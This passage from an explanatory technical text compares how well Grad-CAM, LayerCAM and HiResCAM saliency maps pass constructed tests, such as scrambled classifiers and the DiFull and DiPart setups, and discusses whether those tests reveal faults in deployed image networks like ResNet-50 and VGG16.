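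LayerCAM thus avoids crediting disconnected photographs but barely responds to a scrambled classifier, while Grad-CAM does the reverse. HiResCAM did well on both kinds of test. A method that passes only one kind may still have the fault the other detects.

### Whether constructed cases apply to deployed models

Nobody deploys a scrambled network or one that ignores the bottom of a picture. Binder and colleagues object that a scrambled network is so implausible that it is unclear what practical property the test measures. Rao and colleagues accept that DiFull is artificial, so they also tried a version called DiPart, in which photographs can still influence one another near their borders, and got similar results.

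The objection is strongest for Grad-CAM on networks such as ResNet-50. Grad-CAM's error on unseen regions arises when a network uses the same channel differently at different locations. That cannot happen after the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, which ends like a network built for CAM. The linear layer in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theorem has a separate weight for every location, unlike ResNet's, although they defend their focus on one linear layer by noting that this design has been common since ResNet. DiFull introduces a similar difference between locations into ResNet18 by giving each photograph its own classifier.

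This one failure still refutes the general claim that Grad-CAM highlights only what a network uses. The test replaces nothing, so the result can't be due to an unnatural replacement value. The masked network was also nearly as accurate as the ordinary one, and its mask was not designed to mislead any particular method. Someone who relies on Grad-CAM for a deployed network therefore needs a reason to think that the same fault is absent, such as a final layer that treats all locations alike.

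No such reason applies to an ordinary VGG16, which has separate weights for different locations. Most regions will have some influence on the output, so Grad-CAM is more likely to overstate a region's importance than to assign importance to a region that has none. The masked network does not show how often this happens or how large the errors are.

Success on a constructed case is harder to generalise, because another case may expose a fault that the first did not. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used datasets built from logical rules, so they knew which inputs determined the answer. Every saliency method they analysed missed some necessary information in at least some scenarios.
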